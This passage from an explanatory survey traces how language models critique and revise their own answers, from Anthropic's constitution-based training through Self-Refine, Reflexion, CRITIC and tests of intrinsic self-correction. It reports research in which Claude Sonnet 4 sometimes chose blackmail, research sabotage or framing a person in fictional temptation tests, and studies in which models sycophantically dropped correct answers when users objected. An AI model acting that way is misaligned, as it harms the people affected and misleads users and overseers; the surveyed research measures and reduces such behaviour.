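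### How Anthropic uses written principles now

Anthropic has trained Claude with Constitutional AI since 2023, but the constitution has changed a great deal. In late 2025 a user got the newly released Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long description of its values. Amanda Askell of Anthropic soon confirmed that the company had used the document in training (Willison, 2026, *Claude's new constitution*). The version Anthropic published in January 2026 is more than 35,000 tokens long.

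The old constitution was a list of separate principles, while the new one mostly explains the reasons behind them. Anthropic hopes that a model which understands the reasons will judge unfamiliar situations better than one that has learned only rules. Anthropic uses the document at several stages of training, and Claude writes much of the material for them: texts about the constitution, conversations where it might be relevant, responses that follow it, and rankings of possible responses.

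Some evidence suggests that training of this kind works. Semafor's *Anthropic’s AI ‘constitution’ shows early promise in regulating models’ behavior, researchers say* (2026) reports on a test that broke the constitution into 205 rules and found that newer models, which Anthropic had trained on it, were much less likely to violate those rules than older ones. But newer models differ from older ones in many other ways, so this comparison can't show how much the constitution contributed, let alone how much any single step in producing the training data did.

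*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, May 2026) comes closer to isolating such a step. It studied fictional situations that tempt a model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 gave in 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 examples in which the assistant resisted very similar temptations lowered the rate only to 15%.

They had much more success with conversations in which a user faces the dilemma and asks for advice. In one, a security architect for a power grid asks how much automated defences should be allowed to do without human approval. Claude's answer discusses the trade-offs, suggests different rules for actions of different severity, and leaves the final threshold to the people responsible for the grid.

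To produce such an answer, Claude first writes a draft under an instruction to follow the constitution. It then reviews the whole conversation alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrites the draft to fit that section more closely. The rewritten answers become training data, much as the revisions did in 2022.

This last step was crucial. When Kutasov and colleagues left it out, the trained model misbehaved in 19% of cases, almost as often as Sonnet 4 had before training. With the rewriting step, the rate was about 1%. Leaving out an earlier step, in which Claude improved the users' questions, raised the rate only to 2%, a difference within the margin of error.

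This is strong evidence that rewriting answers under written principles can matter a great deal, at least in these tests. It doesn't show whether a written critique helps, because the procedure asks Claude to review and rewrite without a separate critique in between, and the experiment removed that whole step at once. The procedure resembles direct revision, which Bai and colleagues had found to work about as well as critique followed by revision for large models. Kutasov and colleagues also did not compare rewriting with drawing several drafts and keeping the best.

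Anthropic has applied the techniques from this work to every production model since Opus 4.5, though most of the experiments used its small and mid-sized models. It also has a fresh copy of Claude review and edit each synthetic training document about the constitution. Kutasov and colleagues expect that newer models could draft and rewrite the advice conversations in a single step.

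## Self-Refine and Reflexion, revision loops made by prompting

Anthropic had its model criticise and revise answers to produce training data. In March 2023, two groups of researchers published Self-Refine and Reflexion, methods that leave out the training. The model goes through the loop of criticism and revision each time it receives a task, guided only by instructions and worked examples.

### Self-Refine

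Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, used one model for three jobs, with a separate prompt for each. Given an input x, the model M first writes an answer:

y₀ = M(p_gen, x)

It then writes a critique of its latest answer, y_t:

fb_t = M(p_fb, x, y_t)

Finally, it writes a new answer:

y_{t+1} = M(p_refine, x, y₀, fb₀, …, y_t, fb_t)

Each p is a prompt containing a few worked examples. The revision prompt also includes every earlier answer and critique, so the model is less likely to repeat a mistake. The loop stops after a set number of rounds (at most four in the main experiments) or when the critique contains a stop signal, such as a high enough score.

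In one example, the first answer is a program that adds the numbers from 1 to N one at a time. The critique is that this is slow and that the program should use the formula N(N+1)/2 instead, and the revised program does so. Madaan and colleagues chose their worked examples to encourage critiques like this one, which point to a particular part of the answer and propose a change.

They tested the loop on seven tasks with three OpenAI models. The table gives the scores before and after revision.

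| Task | GPT-3.5 | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse the sentiment of a review | 8.8 → 30.4 | 11.4 → 43.2 | 3.8 → 36.2 |
| Reply in a conversation | 36.4 → 63.6 | 40.1 → 59.9 | 25.4 → 74.6 |
| Make a program faster | 14.8 → 23.0 | 23.9 → 27.5 | 27.3 → 36.0 |
| Make a program more readable | 37.4 → 51.3 | 27.7 → 63.1 | 27.4 → 56.2 |
| Solve school maths problems | 64.1 → 64.1 | 74.8 → 75.0 | 92.9 → 93.1 |
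| Invent an acronym | 41.6 → 56.4 | 27.2 → 37.2 | 30.4 → 56.0 |
| Write a sentence using 20–30 given words | 28.0 → 37.0 | 44.0 → 67.0 | 15.0 → 45.0 |

These scores are mainly of historical interest, since all three models are several generations old. For reviews, replies and acronyms, a language model compared the first output with the final one, and the two numbers are the percentages of comparisons each output won. GPT-4's 25.4 and 74.6 for conversation mean that the judge preferred the revised reply about three times as often as the original. People judging GPT-4's replies also favoured revision, but by a smaller margin. They preferred the revised reply in 54% of cases and the original in 16%, and saw no difference in the other 30%.

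Mathematics was the clear exception. ChatGPT's critique was "everything looks good" for 94% of the solutions, although about a quarter of them were wrong. A wrong step in a plausible calculation is harder to spot on a second reading than a missing word in a sentence. When Madaan and colleagues used the correct answers to send only wrong solutions back for revision, GPT-3.5 gained 4.8 percentage points and GPT-4 gained 0.7.

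### How much the critique added

Madaan and colleagues also ran the loop without critiques, and with generic ones such as "Improve the efficiency of the code". For making programs faster, ChatGPT scored 27.5 with specific critiques, 26.0 with generic ones and 24.8 with none. For acronyms, the corresponding GPT-3.5 scores were 56.4, 54.0 and 48.0. The differences on both tasks are small compared with the uncertainty in the scores. Critiques made a much larger difference for reviews, where ChatGPT scored 43.2 with specific critiques, 31.2 with generic ones and zero with none. On two of the three tasks, most of what the loop achieved did not depend on a specific critique, much as OpenAI and Anthropic had found.

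The loop did better against repeated sampling. People preferred ChatGPT's revised output to all four first drafts it had written for comparison, which is a harder test than beating one of them. But Madaan and colleagues did not compare the loop with choosing among several direct revisions, which had seemed the strongest baseline in OpenAI's experiment.

Some of the gain may also have come from weak first prompts. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) put clearer instructions in the first prompt of the sentence-writing task, and the first answers scored 81.8, higher than any revised answers in the original experiment.

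Revision usually failed because the critique was flawed. Madaan and colleagues read 35 failures on two tasks, solving maths problems and making programs faster. In 33% of them the critique misidentified where the error was, and in 61% it suggested an unsuitable fix. In the other 6%, the model misapplied a good critique. They also read 35 successes, and in a third of those the model improved its answer even though the critique was partly wrong.

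Later rounds could also undo earlier gains. In one run, the model scored its four successive acronyms 11, 17, 12 and 17 out of 25. For this task, the loop kept the highest-scoring acronym instead of the last one. Anthropic's four rounds of revision had no such safeguard.

The loop did not work with Vicuna-13B, a weaker open model with 13 billion parameters. It often failed to write a critique in the required format, and it repeated its old answer even when the researchers supplied a good critique. When ChatGPT criticised and revised Vicuna's maths solutions, accuracy rose from 24% to 40.5%, but this was still far below the roughly 75% that ChatGPT achieved when it solved the problems from scratch.

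### Reflexion

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) presents a loop designed for agents, which are models that carry out a task through a series of actions. An actor attempts the task, and an evaluator scores the attempt, often only as a success or a failure. After a failure, a third component reads the record of the attempt and writes a short reflection on what went wrong and what to do next time. The reflection goes into a memory that the actor reads before trying again. The memory holds only the last one to three reflections, because the models of the time could not read very long prompts.

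Shinn and colleagues call this "verbal reinforcement". The agent carries its experience forward as text rather than through updates to the model's parameters, as in ordinary reinforcement learning.

One Reflexion example comes from AlfWorld, a set of simulated household tasks that the agent carries out through text. The agent has to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It finds both on the first desk and picks up the mug, but then walks to a second desk and tries to switch on a lamp that isn't there. In its reflection, it concludes that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, and notes that the lamp is on the first desk. On its next attempt, it goes to that desk, picks up the mug, turns on the lamp and succeeds. It still picked up the mug first, so it benefited from remembering where the lamp was, not from the advice about the order.

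The agent got that fact from the simulated world, which makes Reflexion different from a model rereading its own answer. The loop also needs a signal that an attempt has failed, and this signal varied from task to task.

| Task | What counts as a failed attempt |
|---|---|
| AlfWorld | The agent gets the same response to the same action more than three times in a row, or takes more than 30 actions. In a second version, a language model judges the attempt. |
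| HotpotQA, questions that draw on several Wikipedia articles | The agent's answer does not exactly match the correct one. |
| Programming | The program fails tests that the model wrote for it. |

With the simple rule for AlfWorld, GPT-3 completed 130 of 134 tasks within 12 attempts. An agent that also restarted but wrote no reflections stopped improving after about six attempts and finished 22 percentage points lower. AlfWorld reports when a task is complete, so the rule only had to detect when the agent was stuck.

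The signal for HotpotQA is harder to justify because, as Huang and colleagues objected, a user who already had the correct answer would not need the agent. The experiment still provides some evidence about the reflections themselves. On only 100 questions, Shinn and colleagues compared an agent that could see the record of its last attempt with one that also wrote a reflection, and the reflection added 8 percentage points.

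Reflexion's best-known result is on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, where it raised GPT-4's score from 80.1% to 91.0%. The model wrote up to six tests for each problem, ran its program on them, and used the results and its reflection to write a new version. It had no access to the hidden tests that determined the final score.

On MBPP, another set of Python problems, the same method lowered the score from 80.1% to 77.1%. The tests the model wrote explain much of the difference between the MBPP and HumanEval results. Programs that passed all of these tests were still wrong 16.3% of the time on MBPP, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval. These errors remained because the loop stops once the tests pass.

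Shinn and colleagues then removed the tests and the reflections separately, using 50 hard Rust programming problems. GPT-4 solved 60% on its first attempt. With reflections but no tests, it fell to 52%, because it could not tell which programs were already correct and damaged some of them. With tests but no reflections, it stayed at 60%, and with both it reached 68%. A difference of 8 points is only four problems, so the result is suggestive at best, but it fits the idea that a model needs reliable evidence of failure before a written diagnosis can help.

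Reflexion also failed in some settings. A small open model solved 26% of the HumanEval problems with or without it. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the agent wrote unhelpful reflections, and the researchers stopped the test after four attempts because the agent showed no sign of improvement.

### Running the code and consulting tools

Two methods from the following months made more use of external feedback, which is information from outside the model about whether its answer is right.

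Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug*, had a model run its program and explain it line by line before fixing it. Programmers call this rubber duck debugging, after the practice of finding mistakes by explaining code to a toy duck. In one example, the task is to find customers who have both an order marked "On Road" and an order marked "Shipped". The model's first database query returns customers with either kind of order, and its explanation of the query identifies the mismatch with the task. Its second query looks for a single order with both labels, which cannot exist, so it returns an empty table. The third finds the two groups of customers separately and keeps those who appear in both.

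When Codex, an OpenAI model for code, translated programs from C++ to Python, 80.4% of its first translations were correct. The loop raised this to 89.3% when the only feedback from the tests was that the program was wrong. Adding the test results to the feedback raised accuracy to 91.6%, and adding the model's own explanation of the code raised it to 92.5%. Most of the gain came from knowing which programs had failed. The same tests determined the final score, so the model could keep revising a program until it passed.

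Without running the tests, Codex reached at most 83.9%, and GPT-3.5 did not improve. Chen and colleagues also reported preliminary evidence that asking the model to describe errors in its program's logic did not improve results beyond a line-by-line explanation. On this task, an ordinary description of the code seems to have been as useful as a critique.

*CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, May 2023) extended the approach beyond code. The model checked factual answers with Google, ran its maths programs in a Python interpreter, and sent text to Perspective, a service that scores how toxic a passage is. It used the results to write a critique and then corrected its answer.

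On factual questions, most of the improvement came from search. ChatGPT's average score, which measures how closely the words of its answers match the correct ones, rose by 7.7 points with search and by 2.3 points when the model had to make up its own evidence instead. An older OpenAI model gained 5.6 points with search and did not improve without it.

Gou and colleagues also compared the loop with best-of-N, using the correct answers to help both methods. Correction with search scored 3.3 to 4.5 percentage points higher. Search results can supply facts that the model would not produce however many times it tried, which may be why the critiques had a clearer advantage here than in OpenAI's work on summaries.

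Tools mattered less in mathematics. ChatGPT's score on the school problems rose from 72.5% to 78.2% with the interpreter and to 77.0% without it, so most of the gain did not depend on the tool. Even the gain without the interpreter was much larger than Self-Refine's with ChatGPT on the same problems, which suggests that the details of the prompts matter a great deal. For toxic text, the benefit disappeared without Perspective, but the researchers also used Perspective to score the results, so the loop was directly optimizing the measure used to evaluate it.

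### Where the loops came from

All four methods resemble what OpenAI trained its summarisation models to do in 2022. Their citations show that some of the researchers built on that work, while others probably had a similar idea independently.

CRITIC draws most clearly on oversight research. Gou and colleagues cite OpenAI's experiment as evidence that a model's feedback on its own work is more limited than human feedback, which they give as a reason to add tools. They also cite the experiment for best-of-N.

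Self-Refine showed that prompting alone could get a model to criticise and revise its own answers on many unrelated tasks, with the revised answer going straight to the user. The paper overstates its novelty when it describes this as the only method in which a model writes feedback on its own output and then uses that feedback to refine it. OpenAI's models had already done so after special training, and Anthropic's had done so with prompts in Constitutional AI. Madaan and colleagues cite both, so they knew that models could criticise and revise their own answers.

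Madaan and colleagues compare the loop to the way people redraft an email, and cite psychological research on writing and problem-solving. They suggest that the closest earlier method may be Self-Correction (2022), which trains a separate model to improve an answer without a written critique. They also discuss an editing model that learned from changes to Wikipedia articles and a program-repair system that used compiler error messages. Repeated revision was already familiar from this research, but the models in it did not write critiques of their own work.

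They also cite work on learning from feedback in ordinary language, where people write the critiques. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) tested whether models could follow feedback to remove particular offensive words from a sentence. Only the largest model, with 175 billion parameters, did so with any regularity. A sequel, *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023), compared summaries that a model had revised with and without human feedback. The win rate was 63.9% with feedback and 59.4% without it, so even critiques written by people added only 4.5 percentage points.

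Self-Debug grew mainly out of research on program repair. Chen and colleagues cite OpenAI's experiment and Constitutional AI as evidence that models can write useful critiques, but note that nobody had yet shown this for code. They asked the model to explain its code instead, because models were already known to be good at describing their own solutions.

Reflexion looks most like a parallel invention. Its reference list includes neither OpenAI's experiment nor Constitutional AI. Shinn and colleagues credit the idea for the memory to earlier work on improving a policy through examples in the prompt, and they built their agents on ReAct, a method in which a model alternates between reasoning and acting. The October 2023 version of the paper cites Self-Refine, but the two methods first appeared in the same month, and Madaan and colleagues call Reflexion concurrent work. Nothing in the paper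 suggests that the loop came from research on oversight, though the missing citations don't rule out indirect influence.

None of the four methods kept the original purpose of helping a person judge an answer. Shinn and colleagues came closest by suggesting that people could monitor an agent's reflections before it uses a tool, but they did not test this.

### Use in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now often treat these loops as one way to use more computation on an answer. *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) classifies Self-Refine this way.

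Agent researchers still use Reflexion. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) combines it with ReAct in an agent that controls household devices. An evaluator scores the record after each action, and a score of zero prompts the model to write a new plan. The agent keeps only the three most recent plans. This design is nearly the same as the 2023 one, except that the agent can reflect after a single action instead of waiting for the whole attempt to fail. This one example doesn't show how common the method is in commercial agents.

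Newer models do not necessarily benefit from the original prompts. *Beyond Output Critique* (Wan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested one round of each method on puzzles and competition maths. Self-Refine raised GPT-4o's average accuracy from 34% to 36%, but lowered that of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, from 69% to 61%. Reflexion left GPT-4o's average unchanged and lowered DeepSeek-R1's to 55%. Self-Refine did worst on a puzzle in which the model must write an arithmetic expression equal to 24. There, DeepSeek-R1 corrected a wrong answer in 5% of all cases and replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in 38%. Wan and colleagues were promoting a rival method, and one round is a limited test of loops designed to run for several.

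## Tests of self-correction without outside information

Reflexion and CRITIC gave a model new information between attempts, such as a failed test or a search result. In October 2023, Huang and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested what a model could do without such information. They used the term "intrinsic self-correction" for revision based only on the question, the model's earlier answer and its own critique.

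They asked why a model that can correct its answer doesn't give the correct answer to begin with. One possible reply is that checking an answer can be easier than producing one, which is also the argument for using critics. But this only helps if the model checks well, and the 2023 models did not do so on the reasoning tasks in this study.

### Accuracy before and after revision

Huang and colleagues used three datasets. GSM8K has 1,319 school maths problems, and CommonSenseQA has 1,221 multiple-choice questions about everyday life. They also took 100 questions from HotpotQA, the same ones used in Reflexion, and the models had to answer these from memory. GPT-3.5 answered all the questions. To save money, the other models answered a random 200 from each of the two larger datasets.

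On maths and common-sense questions, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 first gave an answer. They were then told to "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer." and, after that, "Based on the problems you found, improve your answer." A second round repeated the review and the revision. GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2 received a more neutral review prompt, which told them to assume that the answer could be either correct or incorrect.

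The table gives the percentage of correct answers. For the last column, the researchers stopped the loop as soon as an answer was correct.

| Model | Dataset | First answer | Round 1 | Round 2 | Stopped when correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | HotpotQA | 26.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
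| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |
| GPT-4 | HotpotQA | 49.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 | 59.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | GSM8K | 91.5 | 88.0 | 90.0 | not tested |
| GPT-4-Turbo | CommonSenseQA | 84.0 | 81.5 | 83.0 | not tested |
| Llama-2 (70B) | GSM8K | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 | not tested |
| Llama-2 (70B) | CommonSenseQA | 64.0 | 37.5 | 36.5 | not tested |

Without the correct answers, revision never raised accuracy, though it sometimes helped on individual questions. In one problem, a host needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest because a quarter of the guests won't come. GPT-3.5 subtracted the absent guests and then multiplied by 0.75, which deducted the absences twice. It found the mistake when it reviewed its answer, and its revised answer was correct.

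In another problem, Terry eats two yogurts a day, and four yogurts cost $5. GPT-3.5 correctly calculated that he spends $75 in 30 days. When it was then asked to find problems with its answer, it again worked out that he spends $2.50 a day, but multiplied by 15 instead of 30 and changed its answer to $37.50. On the maths problems, GPT-3.5 kept its answer about three-quarters of the time. When it changed an answer, it was more likely to make a right answer wrong than to correct a wrong one.

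The large drop on CommonSenseQA probably has to do with the wrong options, which are often loosely related to the question. One question asks what a fencing thrust with a sharp sword towards a person would result in. GPT-3.5 correctly chose "puncture wound", but on review it reasoned that fencers usually use blunted swords and switched to "competition". A model that has to find something wrong with its answer can usually make some case for another option.

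The wording of the review prompt affected the results. With "Verify whether your answer is correct, and provide an explanation", GPT-4-Turbo scored half a percentage point lower after two rounds than it did at first on both datasets, a difference of one question out of 200. Its results therefore show that revision didn't help, but they are weak evidence that it did harm. Llama-2 lost at least 20 points with each of the three prompts the researchers tried.

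### Why earlier studies had found gains

Huang and colleagues identified three problems with earlier evidence for self-correction. One was that some studies used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising. Right answers are then never revised, so accuracy cannot fall. On a multiple-choice test, this method also rewards guessing. GPT-3.5 got 24.2% of the five-option CommonSenseQA questions wrong. Randomly guessing among the untried options would correct half of these errors on average within two rounds, raising the score to 87.9%. Self-correction that used the correct answers this way reached 89.7%, so most of its gain required no skill at correction.

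Other studies had compared a loop with a single answer, although the loop used several times as much computation. Huang and colleagues repeated an experiment in which three copies of ChatGPT answered a maths problem, read one another's answers and answered again. After two rounds of debate, which took nine responses in all, accuracy was 83.0%, compared with 76.7% for a single answer. But taking the most common of nine independent answers, a method called self-consistency, was right 88.2% of the time. They concluded that the debate had worked as a kind of vote. Voting needs answers that can match exactly, as numbers can, so it isn't an option for summaries or essays.

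The third problem was a weak first prompt, as in Self-Refine's sentence-writing task. The first prompt didn't make clear that the model had to use every word on the list, but the critique prompt asked which words were missing. When the researchers used a clearer first prompt of their own, revision lowered the score from 81.8 to 75.1.

These objections concern reasoning. Huang and colleagues accepted that self-correction could work for style or safety, since a model may be able to recognize an inappropriate reply even if it can't find an error in its own calculation.

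### The condition for a gain

Whether revision raises accuracy depends on three quantities. Let p be the share of first answers that are right, f the fix rate and b the break rate. After revision, the model still has the right answers it didn't break, p(1 − b), and has gained the wrong answers it fixed, (1 − p)f. Its new accuracy is

p′ = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)f.

Subtracting p gives the change:

p′ − p = (1 − p)f − pb.

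This is positive only if

f/b > p/(1 − p).

Suppose a model fixes 15% of its wrong answers and breaks 5% of its right ones. If it starts with 80 right answers out of 100, it breaks 4 and fixes 3, so its accuracy falls to 79%. If it starts with 40, it breaks 2 and fixes 9, so its accuracy rises to 47%. Its accuracy stays the same if it starts at f/(f + b), where f is the share of wrong answers it fixes and b is the share of right answers it breaks. In this example, that is 75%.

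If these rates stayed the same in every round, repeated revision would move accuracy toward 75%, raising it for models that start below that level and lowering it for models that start above. In practice the rates probably change, because a model that has confirmed an answer once is likely to confirm it again.

The condition is very hard for accurate models to meet. GPT-4 started at 95.5% on GSM8K, so its fix rate had to be more than 21 times its break rate for accuracy to rise. Even if it had fixed every wrong answer, it would have lost accuracy by breaking more than 4.7% of the right ones. Using the correct answers to decide when to stop the loop sets the break rate b to zero, so any fix raises accuracy.

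Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, reports two results that show how much a model's starting accuracy matters. On maths problems, Llama-3.1-8B fixed 35% of its wrong answers and made 19% of its right ones wrong. Its accuracy rose by 25.5 percentage points because it had started at 17%. Llama-3.1-70B, answering questions about short texts, also fixed 35% of its wrong answers and made only 5% of its right ones wrong, but its accuracy fell by 1.1 points because it had started at 89%.

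### Finding an error and fixing it

A model can have a low fix rate because it doesn't notice its errors or because it can't repair them. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues tested error detection and repair separately in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023).

Researchers collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 had written for five tasks: sorting words, tracking objects that people swap, logical deduction, arithmetic and closing brackets in the right order. For four of the tasks, at least three people marked the first mistake in each solution. These annotators had no special expertise but agreed almost perfectly. In one solution, PaLM 2 had to sort "credulity", "hypochlorite", "phone" and "ponderosa" alphabetically. It left out "hypochlorite" at the fourth step, although its final list was complete and correct.

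The models then had to name the first faulty step or say that there was none. GPT-4 did best but was right only 53% of the time, even when it could judge each step separately. GPT-3.5 managed 15% at most.

More thorough checking also caused more false alarms. On solutions without a mistake, accuracy fell when the models had to judge every step, and fell further when they also wrote their reasoning about each one. Tyen and colleagues suggest that each judgement is another chance to report an error that isn't there.

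In one test of correction, researchers told PaLM 2 which step contained the mistake. The model rewrote that step differently and continued from there. This corrected between 18% and 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the task, and made between 0% and 11% of the right answers wrong. When the model restarted from a random step instead, it corrected 5% to 22% of the wrong answers and made 7% to 16% of the right ones wrong.

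The change in accuracy again depends on the starting accuracy. At the rates for tracking objects, a starting accuracy of 50% would rise to 68.6%, but one of 99% would fall to 92.8%.

These results support the idea that finding errors was a major obstacle, but the test made correction easier than it would normally be. PaLM 2 revised a solution only if the dataset recorded a mistake in it, so it couldn't spoil solutions that had none. The model also retried from the recorded mistake without reading or writing a critique. Madaan and colleagues found that Self-Refine failed more often because of unsuitable fixes than because it located the error wrongly, so knowing where the mistake is may not be enough on other tasks.

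Tyen and colleagues also trained a smaller version of PaLM 2 to locate mistakes, using four tasks at a time and testing it on the fifth. On four of the five tasks, it did better than the large model, which was given only three examples. But its accuracy was only between 6% and 38%. They estimated that, for most tasks, accuracy would have to reach about 60–70% before the gains on wrong answers outweighed the losses on right ones.

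### Giving up an answer when challenged

People who use a chatbot often prompt a second attempt by asking whether it is sure, without writing a critique. Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Are You Sure?* with their FlipFlop experiment. A model answered a question with a fixed set of possible answers, a simulated user challenged the answer, and the model either confirmed or changed it. They ran 67,640 such conversations with ten models, seven tasks and five challenges, leaving out tasks on which a model did little better than chance.

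On average, the models changed 46% of their answers and lost 17 percentage points of accuracy. The wording of the challenge had a large effect.

| Challenge | Answers changed | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| "Are you absolutely certain about that?" | 23.5% | −7.2 |
| "Are you sure?" | 27.3% | −8.1 |
| The user claims a PhD in linguistics and disagrees | 47.0% | −17.9 |
| The user says a teacher called the answer wrong | 54.4% | −22.8 |
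| "I don't think so, are you sure?" | 57.3% | −22.9 |

Every model was more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one, so the models had some ability to detect their errors, but not enough to keep accuracy from falling. GPT-4 changed 30% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones, a ratio of about three. Because its average accuracy was 88%, it needed a ratio of more than seven to avoid losing accuracy. Even if every change to a wrong answer had corrected it, accuracy would have fallen by nearly 6 points, and it actually fell by 6.4. Claude 1.3 changed 60% of its right answers, and its accuracy fell by 35 points.

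Laban and colleagues call this behaviour sycophantic, meaning that the models gave up accuracy to agree with what the user seemed to believe. The experiment is therefore not a pure test of self-correction. The simulated user objected whether or not the answer was right, but the model could not know this, and a real user's disagreement is often a sign of a mistake. The two neutral questions, which express no opinion, are closer to the tests by Huang and colleagues, and accuracy still fell by 7 to 8 points when they were used.

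Laban and colleagues also fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a small open model, on artificial conversations of this kind, which reduced the loss of accuracy by 60%.

### Tasks that are easier to check

In their 2024 critical survey of the field, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi and colleagues argued that researchers often overstated what self-correction could do because they used impractical set-ups or unfair comparisons. If the difficulty for models is judging their own answers, self-correction should work best on tasks where answers are easy to judge.

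*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested that idea on newer models. The tasks included satisfiability (SAT), a version of the true-or-false puzzle from OpenAI's 2022 experiment, where the model can check a proposed solution one condition at a time. They also included BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which require expert knowledge. The table shows accuracy before and after one revision.

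| Model | SAT | BBEH, open answers | BBEH, multiple choice | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6 → 65.0 | 17.0 → 25.7 | 27.8 → 26.5 | 9.5 → 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 → 93.6 | 28.8 → 31.9 | 35.0 → 34.5 | 11.0 → 13.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 → 92.7 | 35.3 → 47.0 | 39.0 → 42.8 | 13.5 → 20.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7 → 82.9 | 38.2 → 43.4 | 42.0 → 47.8 | 16.5 → 23.5 |
| Gemini Pro | 97.0 → 100 | 80.9 → 82.3 | 84.0 → 85.1 | 34.2 → 35.4 |

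"Gemini Pro" refers to two models, because Google withdrew Gemini 3 Pro Preview during the study and the researchers used Gemini 2.5 Pro for HLE.

The SAT results are the clearest success for intrinsic self-correction. The models corrected between half and all of their wrong answers and changed at most 6% of their right answers to wrong ones. They were prompted to check the conditions one by one when revising, and a mistake found this way is hard to dispute.

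The gains on HLE are much less impressive. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 77% of its right answers to wrong ones and corrected 12% of its wrong answers. Its accuracy still rose because only 11% of its first answers were right. A model that mostly guessed on both attempts could produce much the same pattern.

Another likely explanation for the gains on BBEH is the difference between the prompts. The first prompt told the model to act as "a precise short-answer engine", while the revision prompt said it could think step by step. Stav and colleagues checked that the revision prompt contained no new information about the task, but letting a model reason can help as much as giving it information. The first prompt looks like the kind of weak prompt that Huang and colleagues had warned about. Gemini Pro may have gained so little because it was already reasoning before its first answer.

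Stav and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 rate the 23 kinds of task in BBEH. Revision tended to help more on tasks that the models rated as easier to check (a rank correlation of 0.65) and on those they rated as needing more reasoning (0.54). Scores rose 16 points on logic puzzles about who owns what and fell 4 points on film recommendations. Having more room to reason on the second attempt could explain the link with reasoning. It less easily explains the link with easy checking, which also fits the SAT results.

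The tests also included word games, which may have several good moves. In Codenames, a player gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to certain words and away from others. Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its clue in 99% of cases, and its score fell. The other four models' scores rose, though two of the increases were not statistically significant.

### Which findings hold for newer models

Models still tend to change right answers to wrong ones when they revise. Zhang tested 29 open models with up to 123 billion parameters on GSM8K, on yes-or-no questions about short texts (BoolQ), and on questions about whether correlations support a causal claim (Corr2Cause). Revision lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and dataset. Most of the losses were on BoolQ, where 20 of 28 models did worse. Those models had started with 78% to 91% accuracy, so they had few wrong answers to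 fix, and changing even a small share of their right answers could outweigh the gains.

Some of the gains are hard to interpret. Llama-3.1-70B got only 35% of the GSM8K problems right on its first attempt, although its predecessor Llama-2 had scored 62% on a sample of them in 2023. The set-up must have lowered the newer model's score, and a second attempt may have partly made up for that. On Corr2Cause, three models had the same first score, 84.77%, and few others scored higher. That would make sense if about 85% of the questions had the same correct answer and these models always gave it. If so, Qwen3-Coder's rise from 56% to 84% could simply mean that it gave that answer more often.

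When a strong reasoning model already gets most answers right, self-correction can break as many answers as it fixes. Wan and colleagues tested OpenAI's o3-mini on the puzzle about making 24, where its initial accuracy was 86.7%. One round of Self-Refine fixed about 85% of its wrong answers but broke about 13% of its right ones, leaving its accuracy unchanged. Across all five of their tasks, Self-Refine lowered o3-mini's average accuracy from 73% to 70%, and Reflexion lowered it to 72%.

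The SAT results contradict the blanket claim that models cannot correct their own reasoning. Wan and colleagues' own method also raised o3-mini's average to 78% and DeepSeek-R1's from 69% to 72% without outside information. It has the model write out the problem's variables and constraints before revising, instead of criticising its answer, so these gains are evidence that a second attempt helps but not that critiques do.

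The wording of the prompt still matters. Zhang gave 11 models the same first answers to BoolQ questions with five different instructions, ranging from strong encouragement to keep the answer to strong encouragement to change it. All five lowered average accuracy, and a neutral request to check the answer lowered it least. When pushed harder to change their answers, the models corrected more wrong answers but abandoned even more right ones. Neither Zhang nor Stav and colleagues repeated the FlipFlop experiment, so their results don't show whether newer models are better at keeping a right answer when a user objects.

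Zhang also tried to predict when revision would help. A small classifier used features of the first answer, such as the model's confidence, to decide whether the model should revise it. On BoolQ, Qwen2.5-7B scored 80.8% with its first answers, 72.3% when it always revised and 86.0% with the classifier. But on Corr2Cause, the classifier prevented Qwen3-Coder from improving at all. Zhang calls these results exploratory, partly because the records don't show that every classifier was tested on questions it hadn't seen in training. The method also needs a set of questions with known answers, although the model doesn't see those answers when it revises.

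The objection about computation still applies to both studies, because neither Zhang nor Stav and colleagues compared revision with a majority vote among the same number of answers. For SAT, the natural comparison would be to draw several solutions and keep one that the model judges correct, since it can evidently check them.

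## CriticGPT and the review of ChatGPT's code

While other researchers tested whether models could correct their own answers, OpenAI returned to using models to write critiques for people. In June 2024 it presented CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that points out errors in ChatGPT's code. Its critiques were meant for the contractors who rate ChatGPT's answers for RLHF.

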